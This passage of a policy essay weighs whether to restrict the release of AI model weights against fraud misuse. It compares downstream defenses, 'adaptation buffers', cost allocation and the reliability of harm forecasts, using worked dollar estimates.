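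The decision on the weights need not be permanent. If banks started holding first payments to new accounts for a day and this halved the losses, the estimate would fall to between $9 million and $33 million, and the developer could then publish them.

The trial would itself do some harm, since a million users would include about 200 fraudsters, who would find about 45 extra victims in three months. The limit also leaves out benefits. If each of the 20 million people gained $5 a year from the open weights, keeping the weights private could cost up to $100 million, more than the highest estimate of the harm. The real cost would be lower, since many of those people could use the hosted service. But a sensible regulator would let the developer argue that the benefits justify going over the limit, and would place more value on benefits that depend on open weights, such as private or offline use.

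### The case against controlling release

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, think defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model. They point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is often the web page it links to, which the model can't access. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write legitimate emails too.

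Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to whole attacks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An attacker may have a model collect public information about a company's employees, choose some of them and write to each one. Each task looks harmless, and only the attacker's own program connects them. Squire's furniture sellers, who helped with a scam that nobody had described as one, fit this argument well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

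Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of open weights. Uncensored versions of popular models are already available, and banning them in one country wouldn't keep them from criminals, who could get them elsewhere. He therefore recommends defenses suited to each kind of harm. To counter voice-cloning fraud, for example, phone companies could verify callers' numbers and phones could warn people about unverified calls. He doesn't expect a complete solution, because people fell for similar scams long before AI.

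In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also object to release restrictions on political grounds, because they burden companies that have harmed nobody and people who want the tool for honest purposes. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, a government trying to stop a capability from spreading would need ever more control over what people may publish. It would also rely on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could leave society unprepared.

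### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts much of this but thinks the delay before an ability spreads is valuable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she writes that the frontier gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach once somebody has done so. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but it can't keep a fixed ability scarce for long.

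She calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their spread. Her examples concern hacking and biological weapons, but banks could use such a buffer to prepare for agents that run whole romance scams.

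Toner's idea changes the purpose of a release rule for cheap models. Releasing a cheap model often ends a buffer, because it makes an ability that was expensive or restricted available to everyone. A rule could delay release until particular defenses are ready, whereas a delay with no such plan would only postpone the harm. In the invented case, the developer publishes after banks change how they handle first payments.

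The buffer may be short. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier in December 2026, and few banks could redesign their payment checks in that time. The small models in Braunschweig showed that the buffer has already ended for written phishing. Toner herself warns that defenders may run out of time if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together.

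### Who pays for downstream defenses

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that building up society's defenses doesn't impose costs on AI companies. The expense and effort then fall on others. Banks buy better filters, employees take training, and families learn to doubt a familiar voice on the phone. AI Snake Oil admits that downstream defenses impose "a great cost on the rest of society", and says that developers should morally bear some of it, although no legal tool makes them. Puri adds that these defenses can't work at scale until governments and companies build and fund them.

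AI Snake Oil also cites the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That will sometimes be the developer. In the earlier examples, filters at banks and phone companies cost $16 million and prevented $16 million in fraud, while the developer's identity check cost $2 million and prevented $6 million, or three times as much fraud per dollar. With other figures, the banks could prevent more per dollar, for example if they already had most of the equipment.

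Some harms are hard to stop once a model has produced its output. A bank can stop a payment after a scammer has sent his message, but nobody can make a girl's classmates forget a fake nude they have seen of her. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture consented, but they still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because people lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails. The forum post *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) generalizes from such cases and argues that the best place to intervene varies.

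Much of the argument against controlling release also concerns determined attackers. Rescorla mainly argues that developers can't stop sophisticated or well-funded users, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a model's refusals can deter casual ones. Summed harm may come largely from casual misusers, like the people who stopped asking Grok for images when X began to charge, so a safeguard that a professional could bypass in an hour might still prevent much of this harm.

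### Whether a forecast can bind anyone

The width of the first estimate, from $1.8 million to $180 million, is a more serious problem for the two-part rule. A developer that wants to release its model will argue for the low end and its critics for the high end, and neither can prove the other wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* objects to basing policy on such estimates. It argues that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model of how the events occur, and that neither exists for AI risks. It adds that a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

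This objection is much stronger against estimates of human extinction than against estimates of fraud. Fraud happens every day, so a developer with several earlier models could build up a record of it, much as a car insurer does with accidents. The record would be least useful for a model with a new ability or a new kind of customer. Early users may also differ from later ones, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement as the service grew.

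The forecast also doesn't have to restrict a hosted service for long. In the worked case, it determined only that the developer should start with a million users, and the measured misuse rate determined what happened next. If the forecast was far too high, the developer lost three months. Narayanan and Kapoor want more evidence about how criminals use AI, and they support incident reporting and transparency requirements, so they could favor publishing misuse rates even if they rejected a limit based on them.

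With open weights, the decision depends much more on the forecast. The developer can measure misuse on its own service, but the fivefold increase after publication was a guess. If the true increase was only twofold, the highest estimate falls from $66 million to about $26 million, and the regulator would have kept a useful model private for no good reason. If it was tenfold, the highest estimate is $132 million. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by studying models that are already public, starting with the customers of hosting companies. Until then, a strict limit on open weights would rest mostly on judgment, and developers would have good reason to challenge it in court, as the vape makers did.
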